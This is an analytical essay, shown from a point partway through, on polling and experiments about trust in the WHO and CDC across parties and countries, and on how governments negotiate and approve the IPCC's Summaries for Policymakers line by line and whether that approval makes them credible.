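| WHO | 60% → 22% | 58% → 41% | Steady at about 80% |
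| CDC | 78% → 30% | 64% → 50% | 80% → 81% |
| National Institutes of Health | 72% → 29% | 55% → 44% | 73% → 80% |
| State health departments | 71% → 43% | 56% → 50% | 75% → 73% |

In 2020 SurveyMonkey asked whether people trusted each body to protect Americans from a major outbreak, but in 2022 it asked whether they trusted each to give good guidance on COVID-19. By 2022 "guidance" would have brought to mind masks and vaccines, which the parties disagreed about, so the new wording may have lowered Republicans' reported trust without affecting Democrats'. But the wording is unlikely to explain all 38 points, and Pew had already found Republicans hostile to the WHO in 2020.

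The fall SurveyMonkey found and the rise Pew found may both be real, because their polls covered different periods. SurveyMonkey's first poll came before President Trump suspended American funding for the WHO in April 2020. Much of the fall among Republicans could have happened between that poll and Pew's first one a few weeks later, and more could have happened after Pew's February 2021 poll.

The political scientists A. Burcu Bayram and Todd Shields found that, during the pandemic, Americans who were Democrats, liberals or supporters of international cooperation trusted the WHO more than Republicans, conservatives and nationalists did. They argue that people used these loyalties as shortcuts for deciding whether to trust it. That would be sensible, since hardly anyone has time to compare the WHO's advice with the research, but it would make trust depend heavily on what party leaders said.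 Pew found a similar pattern abroad. In Australia, 69% of people who liked the United Nations approved of the WHO's response, compared with 26% of those who disliked it.

Between 2021 and 2024, Pew recorded a significant fall in the share of Americans who thought their country benefited from belonging to the WHO, while the gap between the parties narrowed from 50 points to 41. Democrats' belief in the benefits must therefore have fallen, and by about 9 points more than Republicans' did, so party loyalty does not fully explain the change. One plausible reason for the decline is that the WHO mattered less to people once the emergency was over.

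Trump first moved to withdraw the United States from the WHO in July 2020, but Joe Biden took office and stopped the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump announced a withdrawal again in January 2025, on the first day of his second term, and it took effect a year later. Pew reports that he gave two reasons, the WHO's handling of the pandemic and the position of the United States as its largest funder. The WHO's mistakes about airborne spread give some support to the first reason, but being right about airborne spread would not have settled the question of who should fund the organization.

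In April 2024, nine months before Trump announced the withdrawal, more than half of Americans thought WHO membership benefited their country, and 38% thought it brought little or no benefit. But only 38% of Republicans saw much benefit, and their party won the election. Few Americans base their vote on WHO membership or most other international questions, so the WHO could lose its largest funder even though most Americans thought membership worthwhile.

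### Performance or who is in charge

Trust in the CDC is one way to test whether people judge a health body by its performance or by who controls it. The CDC answered to a Republican president in March 2020 and a Democratic one in January 2022. Between those dates, Republicans' trust in it fell by 48 points, more than their trust in the WHO did. The WHO had the same Director-General throughout, so a change of leadership cannot explain its losses, though Republican leaders' attitude towards it might.

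Many Republicans seem to have turned against public health measures in general, whoever was responsible for them. Republicans' trust in state health departments fell by 28 points, even though many of these departments answered to Republican governors. Partisanship alone also doesn't easily explain why Democrats' trust in the CDC rose by only one point when their party took control, although at 80% it may not have had much room to rise.

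Even if this was a judgement of performance, opinions about performance were partisan too. In a SurveyMonkey poll, 63% of Democrats found the CDC's guidelines for vaccinated and unvaccinated people clear and easy to understand, compared with 26% of Republicans. Perhaps some Republicans called the guidelines confusing because they disliked the advice, or because they had heard about it mostly from people who mocked it.

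Between 2025 and 2026, US trust in the CDC fell from 77% to 50%, with a Republican administration once again in charge. Democrats and people who lean Democratic make up a little under half of American adults. To account for the whole fall, their trust would have had to drop by about 60 points, more than Republicans' did during the pandemic. Some other people had therefore probably lost trust too, which suggests that partisanship was not the only cause. But the overall figure is not enough to fully separate partisanship from reactions to what the CDC did, because new leaders usually change what an agency does. Someone who stops trusting the CDC after new officials rewrite its advice is reacting to both the officials and the advice.

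British research suggests a third possibility, that trust in scientists depends less on judgements of expertise than on whether people feel scientists are "on the side of people like them." Evidence of competence will do little to persuade people who doubt that scientists serve their interests. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports this finding from a survey of 4,262 adults by the Policy Institute at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. In the survey, 63% of respondents rated their trust in scientists at seven out of ten or higher, but only 42% had high trust in scientists who work in government.

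### Whether the WHO's word changes minds

Polls record what people say about the WHO in general. Experiments can test whether its name makes a particular piece of advice more convincing. In April 2022 Kim, Woo and Yang (2026), in *Effect of international organizations’ direct engagement with the public*, showed 2,865 Americans four statements that corrected myths about COVID-19, in the WHO's own words. Some participants read that the statements came from public health officials. The others read that they came from the WHO, along with one of three descriptions of it:

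- a neutral account of its role
- the same account, with the information that its staff includes more than 8,000 leading health experts
- the same account, with the information that observers had criticised its deference to China and its slowness in declaring an emergency

Participants then rated how much they trusted the advice. Average ratings did not differ detectably between advice from the WHO and advice from domestic officials, or between the descriptions of the WHO that people had read. The criticism about China had no clear effect even on Republicans, possibly because they had already heard it many times.

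The results differed somewhat by party. Independents who had read about the WHO's experts trusted the advice more than independents who thought it came from domestic officials. Republicans seemed to trust the advice less when it came from the WHO, by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, and reading about its experts barely changed this. Kim and colleagues had not registered their hypothesis about independents in advance, and with so many comparisons, one could look significant by chance. They call these results suggestive and say other researchers need to replicate them.

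Participants also took a short quiz on COVID-19. Republicans and Democrats scored almost the same, although Republicans distrusted health authorities far more. This makes it less likely that Republicans' distrust came from ignorance, or that teaching people more facts would remove it.

The WHO's name worked about as well as that of domestic officials, but the experiment could not show whether naming the WHO had any effect, because everyone saw the advice with a source. Other experiments, which Kim and colleagues summarise, suggest that the WHO has some influence. Matsumura and colleagues found that people were more willing to take a vaccine when told the WHO had endorsed it, although endorsements from other credible organisations worked just as well. Heinrich and colleagues found that a WHO endorsement increased Americans' support for buying a foreign vaccine.

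An experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues is closer to the choices governments faced in 2020. It found that support for closing borders fell when people learned that the WHO advised against it. Closing borders is intuitively appealing as a way to keep out disease, so this effect is more impressive than persuading people to wash their hands. WHO advice could also make it politically easier for a government to keep its borders open, if voters hear it.

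All of these experiments concern recommendations, and people may react differently to requirements. Pinto, Rickard and Vreeland tested something nearer to a requirement. When they told people that an international organisation had demanded certain unpopular economic reforms, opposition to the reforms fell. People may be more willing to accept a painful policy if they think their government has no choice. But economic reforms are very different from pandemic measures, and a survey experiment cannot reproduce the effect of months of politicians complaining about foreign interference.

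### Whether trust in the WHO collapsed

The latest international figures come from polls that the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, commissioned in 34 countries in 2025 and 2026. Trust in the WHO rose from 61% to 69% in a year, according to *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions* (Shalal, Reuters, 2026). The foundation's report on the first poll, *Demanding Results* (2025), gave 60% instead of 61%, probably because of rounding. The figure combines people who have "a great deal of trust" with people who have "some trust", and adding two rounded percentages can give a total that is one point out.

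The increase seems to be partly due to a better view of international institutions in general. Trust in the World Bank rose by 9 points over the same year, in the International Monetary Fund by 8 and in the WTO by 7, and none of them had a health record to be judged on. Shalal reports wide discomfort with American and Chinese leadership during a year of war and tariffs, which may have made international institutions look better by comparison. The polling company recruited its 2025 respondents from online panels, which in poorer countries are likely to miss many people without internet access.

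The public relations firm Edelman (2026), which regularly surveys trust, asked people in 16 countries and other markets whom they trusted to tell the truth about health and how to protect the public. It found that 61% trusted "global health authorities", a category that would include the WHO. More people trusted their own doctors (80%), medical scientists (73%), and friends and family (64%), while fewer trusted government leaders (44%). Edelman counts anyone who chooses one of the top four points on a nine-point scale as trusting, so the 61% includes people whose trust is fairly lukewarm.

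Trust in science has changed differently from trust in the WHO. The Wellcome (2026) edition of the Global Monitor surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries, but its headline results concern science in general and give no figure for the WHO. The share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77% in 2018 to 80% in 2020 and has since dropped to 72%, according to Salisbury (2026), in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*. The United States, which has left the WHO, went against the trend, with 52% of Americans trusting science "a lot", twice the global average of 26%. Many Americans evidently do not equate the WHO with science.

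Income also seems to matter. Salisbury reports that 39% of people who were comfortable on their income trusted science "a lot", compared with 20% of those who were finding it difficult to get by. If trust in the WHO works the same way, it may depend partly on economic conditions that the WHO does not control, and a recession could reduce that trust as much as a scientific error could.

In most of the countries where pollsters asked, a majority trusted the WHO or approved of its work during the pandemic, and a majority across the countries in the Rockefeller poll still trusted it in 2026. Its admitted mistakes about airborne spread did not prevent this, probably in part because many people never heard about them. The claim that trust in the WHO collapsed worldwide is therefore wrong, or at least unproven. It is right about Republicans in the United States, whose trust fell by nearly two-thirds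 in under two years by SurveyMonkey's figures, and partly right about American independents. It is also reasonable to say that the WHO was deeply unpopular in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in 2020. The World Values Survey cannot show how far opinion fell there, because it asked about confidence in the WHO between 2017 and 2019 but not in 2020.

People who trust the WHO are not necessarily willing to comply with it. In the Rockefeller Foundation's 2025 poll, 60% of people trusted the WHO. When the same people had to choose, 46% said their country should pursue its own interests even when others disagree, while 44% preferred to compromise. Since 60% and 46% add up to more than 100%, at least some people who trust the WHO also want their country to put its own interests first.

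## How governments approve IPCC summaries line by line

The WHO's officials and advisers write its advice, and governments then decide whether to follow it. At the IPCC, scientists write each report, but government delegates must agree with them on every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers (SPM) before it is published. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore try to change it before the public reads it. How far readers can treat the summary as expert testimony depends on how governments use that opportunity.

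The IPCC assesses published studies rather than doing its own research. Its authors work in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to cut emissions (mitigation). Every five to seven years, each group produces a report, often more than 1,000 pages long, with a Summary for Policymakers (SPM) of roughly 30 pages. A synthesis report then combines the three groups' findings.

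### How a report reaches the delegates

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), experts meet to draft a report's outline, and member governments then decide whether to commission the report and what it should cover. Delegates already argue about wording at this stage. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes oil-producing countries opposing the term "fossil fuel" in outlines. Governments also set the timetable. In November 2025 they had still not agreed on one for the current round of reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers United Nations environmental talks.

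Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and each working group's elected bureau chooses among them. The bureau can also add experts it knows through their publications. For the sixth round of reports, which ended in 2023, the bureaus chose 721 experts from 2,858 nominations, according to Crippa and Bayer's *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (2026). A government can therefore nominate a sympathetic scientist but cannot be sure that the bureau will choose that person.

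The draft then goes through three rounds of review. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first version of the full report. Both governments and experts comment on the second version. In the third round, governments comment on the draft SPM, and the authors revise it once more before the approval session. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

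Governments "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, which means they discuss and agree on each line. They only "accept" the long report, which means they agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject but don't debate it line by line. A delegate who objects to a sentence in chapter 6 can therefore complain about it during the review but can't negotiate it in the final session.

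### Who can refuse a change

In the session, staff project the Summary for Policymakers on a screen, and the people who wrote the section under discussion sit on the podium. Delegates ask for changes, and the authors explain the evidence and offer new wording. If an argument drags on, the chair sends it to a "contact group", which meets in a separate room led by two government delegates, or to a "huddle", which meets informally at the back of the hall or in a corridor. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak.

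To protect the science, the summary for policymakers must agree with the underlying report. The report's authors decide whether a proposed change would break this rule. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, calls them the "designated judges" of this, and De Pryck and Hulme write that the IPCC would attract severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. The authors also decide how much confidence to attach to a finding. When Ecuador questioned the words "high confidence" at a session in 2023, the chair reminded delegates that such qualifiers were the authors' responsibility.

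The authors who judge whether governments' proposed wording is consistent with the full report are not entirely independent. They wrote the text and need governments' agreement to publish it, so they are under pressure to accept compromises they would not have written themselves. According to an IPCC factsheet, the authors may also have to change the full report after the session to match the approved summary, and the IPCC must list these changes in writing. The changes should be small if the authors have already refused any wording that the full report contradicts.

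Governments approve the summary by consensus, so in principle any one of them can hold up a sentence. In practice, lone objectors are discouraged because the IPCC can record a dissenting view, for example in a footnote, and delegates dislike being named there. In 1995 the head of the Saudi delegation, Mohammad Al-Sabban, objected to wording that authors and other delegates had worked out in a contact group without the Saudis. When an author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, Al-Sabban told him that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection to the sentence when it faced being the only country in a footnote.

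The authors can threaten to leave. John Broome, a philosopher who was an author of the 2014 reports, recalls that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from that year's synthesis report, and the authors said they would resign. The delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. Hughes draws on his recollections, as do De Pryck and Hulme.

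Some governments speak much more than others in these sessions. Hughes counted the interventions that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded when governments approved the three working groups' summaries in 2021 and 2022. The European Union and its members made 24% of them, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. About a hundred governments usually attend, but Hughes thinks only about 30 are core participants. Many governments send a single delegate, who cannot be in the main hall and a contact group at the same time.

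### One sentence at the 2023 session

In March 2023 delegates met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the SPM of the synthesis report. One sentence in the draft compared the carbon dioxide that power stations and other fossil fuel infrastructure would emit with the "carbon budget", the amount people can still emit if warming is to stay below a given level. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) records what happened to this sentence.

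The draft stated that projected emissions from existing and planned infrastructure would exceed the remaining budget for 1.5°C of warming. Saudi Arabia asked that the sentence specify emissions from existing infrastructure "without additional abatement". Abatement means preventing some emissions from reaching the air, for example by capturing them at the chimney. The meeting accepted the words but left the whole passage for later.

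The passage came back on Sunday morning, two days after the session should have ended. The new version included the Saudi phrase but no longer mentioned the budget for 2°C. Luxembourg, supported by Germany, asked why the reference had been removed, and China also opposed its removal. Germany said that the phrase about abatement seemed to prescribe a policy. The authors replied that a comparison with 2°C would need a separate statement and that the text was balanced. The United States and India, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted to move on, and the meeting approved the passage.

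The sentence was still true with the Saudi addition, and arguably more precise, since a projection of future emissions has to assume something about how people will run the power stations. But the addition also changed what a reader is likely to conclude. The obvious remedy without the phrase is to close some of the power stations early, whereas with it, fitting them with carbon capture equipment looks like an equally good answer. Hughes found seven occasions in the 2022 session on mitigation when Saudi Arabia tried to add the similar word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions.

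The loss of the headline's reference to 2°C mattered less because a more detailed paragraph below it covered the 2°C budget. But anyone who read only the headline would learn that the infrastructure was incompatible with the stricter target, but not whether it was compatible with 2°C.

A dispute about the cost of renewable energy ended in vaguer language. Denmark, supported by Norway and Germany, wanted the SPM to say that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors proposed saying that keeping emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones, and the meeting approved that wording.

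Governments often failed to get their way. India asked the meeting to delete a sentence saying that carbon dioxide concentrations were higher than at any time in at least two million years, arguing that it gave policymakers nothing to act on. About 20 governments objected, and the sentence stayed unchanged. France proposed adding a figure showing how emissions lead to warming. At least 15 governments supported it, but Saudi Arabia, India and China did not, and the figure was not added. These cases suggest that keeping a finding in the SPM is easier than adding one over determined opposition.

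Fatigue also affected the outcome. By Saturday night many delegates had left to catch flights, including many from developing countries. On Sunday Denmark asked for another headline to give the years when emissions would peak. The United States and Saudi Arabia noted how few people remained and called for the authors' text, which the meeting approved. Exhaustion helped the scientists keep their wording, but it also left the governments most exposed to climate change with the least say.

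### How much the summaries change

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts that governments received for written comment with the versions they approved. The study covered eight summaries for policymakers, four from the 2007 round of reports and four from 2013 and 2014. All eight grew longer, by between 17% and 53%.

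The researchers traced all 886 revisions to one of the eight, the 2014 summary on impacts. Its authors made 598 of them before the session, mostly while responding to governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during it. The session produced about a third of the revisions but 46% of the growth in length.

Mach and colleagues assigned up to two purposes to each revision. For each stage, the table shows the main purposes as a share of all the purposes they assigned.

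| Purpose of the revision | Before the session | During the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| More complete coverage and examples | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

The session produced few changes to how strongly the text qualified its claims. One would expect many if governments had spent the session trying to make the science look doubtful. Delegates seem to have been much more interested in adding examples they cared about and in which findings the text stressed.

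Three of the study's four authors, including Mach, had also edited the report whose summary they traced. They say they chose that summary because they knew it best, and they had an unusually good knowledge of why each change happened. But they were also classifying revisions they had helped to negotiate. An editor who had agreed to soften a sentence might sincerely record the purpose as "balance", where an outsider would have called it a concession. The word counts don't depend on such judgements, but they don't show whether the words are a useful explanation or a string of caveats.

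Politically sensitive passages usually grew too. In the 2013 summary on physical science, a passage about the apparent slowdown in warming, which journalists had emphasized, grew from 54 words to 128. In the 2014 summary on impacts, findings about global economic losses grew from 113 words to 259. When delegates disagree about a finding, the easiest way to satisfy them all is often to add what each thinks is missing. The 2022 summary on mitigation grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted it to be too long to circulate widely.

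### What governments removed in 2014

The 2014 summary on mitigation also grew by 27% overall, but it lost some of its most important material. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Delegates also removed figures that showed emissions for countries grouped by region or income. Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten panels removed.

The dispute over the figures reflected a disagreement about who should pay for cutting emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had required cuts only from developed countries. By 2014 governments were negotiating its successor, the Paris Agreement. Many developed countries wanted to replace the division between developed and developing countries with categories based on income, which would have drawn attention to fast-growing economies such as China's. Several developing countries with rising emissions wanted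 to keep the old division.

Hughes reproduces written comments on the draft in which both sides argue from figures. One government complained that it was "biased and factually incorrect" to say that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change, because developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft concentrated on emissions from 2000 to 2010 and left out historical emissions per person. A summary could include both governments' figures without contradicting itself, but the governments disagreed about which figures negotiators should find in the SPM.

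A contact group worked on the problem for three days but failed to resolve it. Opponents of grouping countries by income said openly that they feared negotiators would use the Summary for Policymakers in the treaty talks. Because the meeting had to approve a summary, it deleted the figures, the accompanying text and all references to the relevant parts of the full report.

The section on international cooperation had a similar problem, because it assessed agreements that the delegates' own governments had made. One government had asked the authors to cut a statement that the Kyoto Protocol did not directly regulate the emissions of developing countries, "which have grown rapidly over the past decade". Robert Stavins, who had helped draft the section, complained to the bureau in a letter, which he later published with the deleted text. Other authors published the missing figures in the journal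 *Science*.

The authors could not use the rule that the SPM must agree with the full report to prevent the deletion. The rule lets them refuse a false sentence, but a summary that leaves out a true finding still agrees with the report. They could only try to persuade the delegates or threaten to walk out, and that threat works only if the governments want the summary more than they want the deletion.

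Governments sometimes approved text even on sensitive subjects. In the same year, authors prepared boxes for two SPMs on the United Nations climate convention's aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. The box in the impacts summary survived long discussions and grew by a third, but governments deleted the one in the synthesis report. Mach and colleagues attribute some of the variation between sessions to how well the scientists chaired them.

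### Whether authors favour their own governments

Since most revisions happen before the session, a government might gain more from sympathetic authors than from a stubborn delegate. Crippa and Bayer tested this on the 2022 mitigation summary. They collected all 4,954 government comments on the draft and checked whether the summary's authors changed the text in response. They excluded editorial comments and those they could not tie to one government and one passage, which left about 3,640. The summary's authors acted on 31% of these.

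For each comment, the researchers calculated what share of the passage's authors worked in the country that sent it, regardless of where they were born. Comments were more likely to lead to a change when this share was higher, and the link was strongest for authors at universities. Each additional percentage point of university authors from the commenting country went with a rise of about 0.7 points in the chance of a change. British academics, for example, made up 12% of the authors behind a paragraph on energy demand, which corresponds to an advantage of about 9 points for British comments on it. When about a third of the authors worked in the commenting country, the estimated chance of a change rose from 43% to 63%. The chance of a deletion rose from 4% to 8%, but the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

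Rich countries supply more authors and can also pay officials to write better comments, which might produce the same pattern without any favouritism. To account for this, Crippa and Bayer compared each country's success on passages where it had many authors with its success where it had few, allowing for some passages being easier to change. But their method doesn't rule out that countries write better comments on the subjects where they have more authors. If British universities are especially strong on energy demand, Britain will probably have more authors on that subject, and its government will probably also get better advice on it. Some of the 20 points could therefore reflect better comments.

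Crippa and Bayer attribute the pattern to career incentives. Authors who please their government might get appointments or see more public money go to their field. Two-thirds of the IPCC authors they surveyed said the reports influenced national research strategies and funding. Direct pressure from governments seems less likely, because authors who worked for ministries and other employers outside research showed no clear favouritism.

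Crippa and Bayer also included an experiment in the survey. They expected it to show the same bias, but it did not. They invited all 1,201 authors from the two most recent rounds of reports. Of these, 225 took part, and the experiment's main results cover 167. Each author read six invented draft statements, each with a government's comment, and said whether they would change the text. About half the comments came from the author's own country and the rest from other countries. Authors were about 5 percentage points less likely to accept a comment from their own country, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

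Crippa and Bayer suggest several reasons why the experiment might have missed a real bias. Participants decided alone, whereas IPCC authors handle each comment as a team, so no individual has to answer for favouring their own country. IPCC authors can also justify a change by pointing to the long report, which the participants did not have. Most participants said that nationality should make no difference, and they may have been careful not to let it influence them. These explanations are plausible, but Crippa and Bayer admit that they thought of them after seeing the results.

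The sample of 167 was also too small. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 400 participants to detect a difference of 5 points reliably. Even 167 would probably have revealed a bias of 20 points, so the experiment is some evidence that individual authors do not strongly and knowingly favour their own governments. Nobody has yet separated favouritism from expertise as explanations for the pattern in the real comments.

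Even if the favouritism is real, accepting a comment does not necessarily distort the science. In one successful comment, the United States asked why solar and wind power had similar capacity but different shares of the electricity market. The authors improved the summary by rewriting the caption to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity as solar panels of the same capacity. But a country with no authors on the chapter might have had less chance of getting an equally good suggestion accepted, which would be unfair.

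### Facts, emphasis and omissions

Governments mostly change the emphasis of the summaries. They add examples and qualifications, and they argue over which true statements should appear in a headline. Changes to facts appear to be rare, because the authors can refuse them and cite the full report. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the statement that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept "very likely".

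If governments have altered the scientists' findings, they most likely did so by changing confidence levels. At another session in 2007, an author reportedly walked out after China and Saudi Arabia objected to a statement about impacts and delegates lowered its certainty, although Hughes notes that accounts differ. If that report is right, governments changed the expert judgement itself, because the scientists' degree of certainty is part of their findings. It would also show that authors can lose control over confidence levels under pressure.

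Omissions are less common than changes of emphasis but probably do more harm. A reader who sees "without additional abatement" can ask why the phrase is there, but could not have known from the 2014 summary alone that figures were missing. Omissions are also most likely when a finding is relevant to what particular governments owe one another, which is when negotiators most need a source that none of them controls. Whether or not approving summaries makes governments trust the IPCC more, they have approved some only after information was left out.

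Governments accept the long report without editing its text, so anyone who suspects that an SPM has left something out can look for it there. This is only a partial safeguard, because few policymakers will look. One author told Hughes that hardly anyone reads a whole chapter except reviewers, other researchers and students.

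## Whether government approval made the IPCC credible

The main argument for letting governments approve each sentence of a summary is that they cannot easily dispute it afterwards. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told delegates at a United Nations summit in 2009 that their own governments had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". According to De Pryck and Hulme, people generally expect that nobody will question an approved statement in other international negotiations.

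A government that approves a sentence commits itself to that sentence but adds no evidence that it is true. Approval may still suggest to outsiders that a reluctant government has run out of good scientific objections. In 2021 Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement that humans had warmed the climate system. It accepted the word once the sentence named the atmosphere, ocean and land instead. A reader can reasonably infer that the Saudi delegates had no good scientific objection left, much as a court gives weight to an admission that harms the person who makes it. This inference works only for statements that a government would rather not have approved, and it can't be used to judge findings that governments removed.

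The effect of approval probably also depends on the audience. Negotiators, judges and the general public use the IPCC's reports for different purposes, and most of the public has probably never heard of the approval session.

### Negotiators

Climate agreements rely on IPCC findings. In Cancun in December 2010, the parties to the United Nations climate convention agreed that deep cuts in emissions were "required according to science, and as documented in the Fourth Assessment Report", to hold warming below 2°C. The International Court of Justice quotes this decision in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, is credited with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

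The 2°C figure is partly a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, so citing the IPCC made the governments' choice look more like a scientific result.

People who have studied the IPCC closely think approval helps. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024), which draws on five years of observation and more than 200 interviews, concludes that approval gives the text "a particular kind of authority" that allows international climate work to proceed. The United Nations Environment Programme and the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity have adopted similar procedures, but their choice shows only that they believed approval worked. Governments have approved IPCC summaries since the first report in 1990, so researchers have no unapproved ones to compare them with.

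In 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, and some of them soon distanced themselves from it. The United States stated in the meeting's record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". At that year's climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. De Pryck attributes this to fear that others would use the report to call for more stringent action, not to a dispute about any particular finding. Approval may have discouraged these governments from arguing about the science, but it did not oblige them to act on the report or even welcome it.

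Negotiators can also accept every sentence in a summary and still disagree about which ones matter. De Pryck reports that they generally struggle to agree on which IPCC conclusions are most relevant to the climate convention and how to use them in its decisions. Once a summary is approved, negotiators seem to argue about what follows from its findings rather than whether they are true. That is useful, since they would make even less progress if they had to debate the cause of global warming every year.

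### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave its opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The judges adopted it unanimously, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They wrote that they would "rely primarily on the IPCC reports", which the participants in the case agreed were the best available science. The participants included the United States, Russia and Kuwait, three of the four governments that had refused to welcome the 2018 report. Their agreement supports the claim that governments find it hard to dispute the IPCC in a new setting, although the United States had changed presidents by the hearings.

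However, the Court gave the participants' agreement as its reason for relying on the reports, and did not mention line-by-line approval at that point. It also used passages that governments had never approved line by line. It quoted a chapter of the 2018 report, which found that 1.5°C of warming "is not considered 'safe' for most nations, communities, ecosystems and sectors". It also cited figures from the full 2022 report on mitigation, which attributed 57% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019 to developed countries, 28% to three developing regions, and 0.4% to the least developed countries. Governments had deleted figures with a similar grouping of countries from their summary in 2014.

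The judges apparently found the chapters as credible as the summaries, which would be surprising if line-by-line approval were the main source of the IPCC's credibility. Governments also accept the long reports as a whole, and this weaker endorsement may have been enough. But when the judges wanted help with the science, they met privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other climate scientists in November 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*.

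The Court's advisory opinion gives IPCC findings some legal importance. It describes the reports as "comprehensive and authoritative restatements of the best available science" at the time of publication. It holds that states must take more care to prevent significant harm when generally recognised evidence shows that such harm is highly probable, so an IPCC finding can affect how much care the law expects of a state. The IPCC gained no power to give orders, because the Court interpreted the law, and the Court's advisory opinions are not binding.

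Approval may matter more in lawsuits against individual governments. De Pryck notes that campaigners have used the summaries' political status when citing them as evidence in climate cases. A government's lawyers would find it awkward to dispute a sentence that its own delegates had approved.

### The public

No survey or experiment seems to have isolated the effect of government approval on public trust in the IPCC. Most of the available research measures trust in climate scientists as a profession, so it cannot show whether approval has any effect.

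The largest of these studies, *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025), covered 69,534 people in 68 countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.50 for climate scientists and 3.62 for scientists in general. People trusted climate scientists less than scientists in general in 43 countries and more in six. The gap is small and may partly reflect the questions, because the survey used 12 questions to measure trust in scientists and only one for climate scientists. In most countries where political views affected the gap, it was wider among people on the right. Columbia University's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum* reports a similar political divide across 26 countries. Trust in that study ranged from 58% in North America to 84% in South Asia.

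Two countries at opposite extremes suggest that links to government could either help or hurt trust in climate scientists. In China, people trusted climate scientists much more than scientists in general. Ghasemi and colleagues connect this with public support for national climate policies and climate scientists' role in them. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people trusted climate scientists much less than other scientists. The researchers suggest that people may associate climate scientists with international projects that extract local resources without benefiting local communities. Both explanations are speculative, but they fit the idea that people judge experts partly by whose interests they seem to serve.

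Government approval may not impress most people. The research institute IIASA surveyed 22,222 people in 22 countries about technologies for deliberately intervening in the climate, and found that they trusted scientists more than politicians. British consumers' confidence in a genetically modified food fell when they learned that the government was satisfied it was safe. If approval works in the same way for the IPCC, telling people about it might reduce their trust in the organization.

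Americans say that some features of research affect whether they believe it. In a 2019 survey of 1,253 adults, described in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 68% said it matters whether scientists are open about their data and methods. Disclosure of funding mattered to 63%, and publication in a peer-reviewed journal to 55%. Respondents were reporting what they think should persuade them, which may differ from what does persuade them.

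An experiment could settle the matter fairly cheaply by telling only some participants that governments had approved a finding. A large American experiment on trust in climate scientists will test 20 interventions, which the researchers chose from more than 100 proposals. According to its published plan, *Preregistration* (2026), these include texts about peer review, the accuracy of old climate models, agreement among scientists, and companies that rely on climate projections, but none about government approval.

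### Other explanations

Review is one of several other features that could explain the IPCC's credibility. *Communicating climate change findings from IPCC reports* describes how experts and governments review the drafts and how IPCC authors must respond to thousands of comments. Because this review covers the full reports, it explains the Court's use of individual chapters better than line-by-line approval does. Sceptics can also look up an objection and see how the authors answered it.

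The number of authors probably adds to the IPCC's credibility too, since the 721 experts chosen for the sixth round of reports are harder to dismiss than a small committee. But they write in teams and look for wording that everyone can accept, so they do not provide 721 independent opinions. In De Pryck and Hulme's book, Hulme cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from the same evidence. This is a reason to trust an assessment of many studies over any single team's findings, but also to worry that seeking agreement can hide real differences.

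The IPCC's treatment of uncertainty is another possible reason. Its authors use two scales, which Jessica O'Reilly explains in a chapter of the same book. One gives a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree about it. The other gives likelihood when the authors can estimate a probability, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The Court often repeated these labels when it cited findings, which suggests that the judges found them useful. The labels also make the text harder to read and give delegates grounds to object. At the 2021 session, Saudi Arabia repeatedly questioned statements that did not use the official terms or were hard to quantify.

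Finally, the IPCC's central findings have held up. In 2007 it judged it "very likely" that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming, and by 2021 it regarded human influence on warming as a fact. The world was 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in the late nineteenth century. A committee could have hundreds of authors, open reviews and unanimous governments and still be wrong. This record is therefore the best of these reasons for believing the IPCC, because it is the only one that directly concerns whether its past findings were right.

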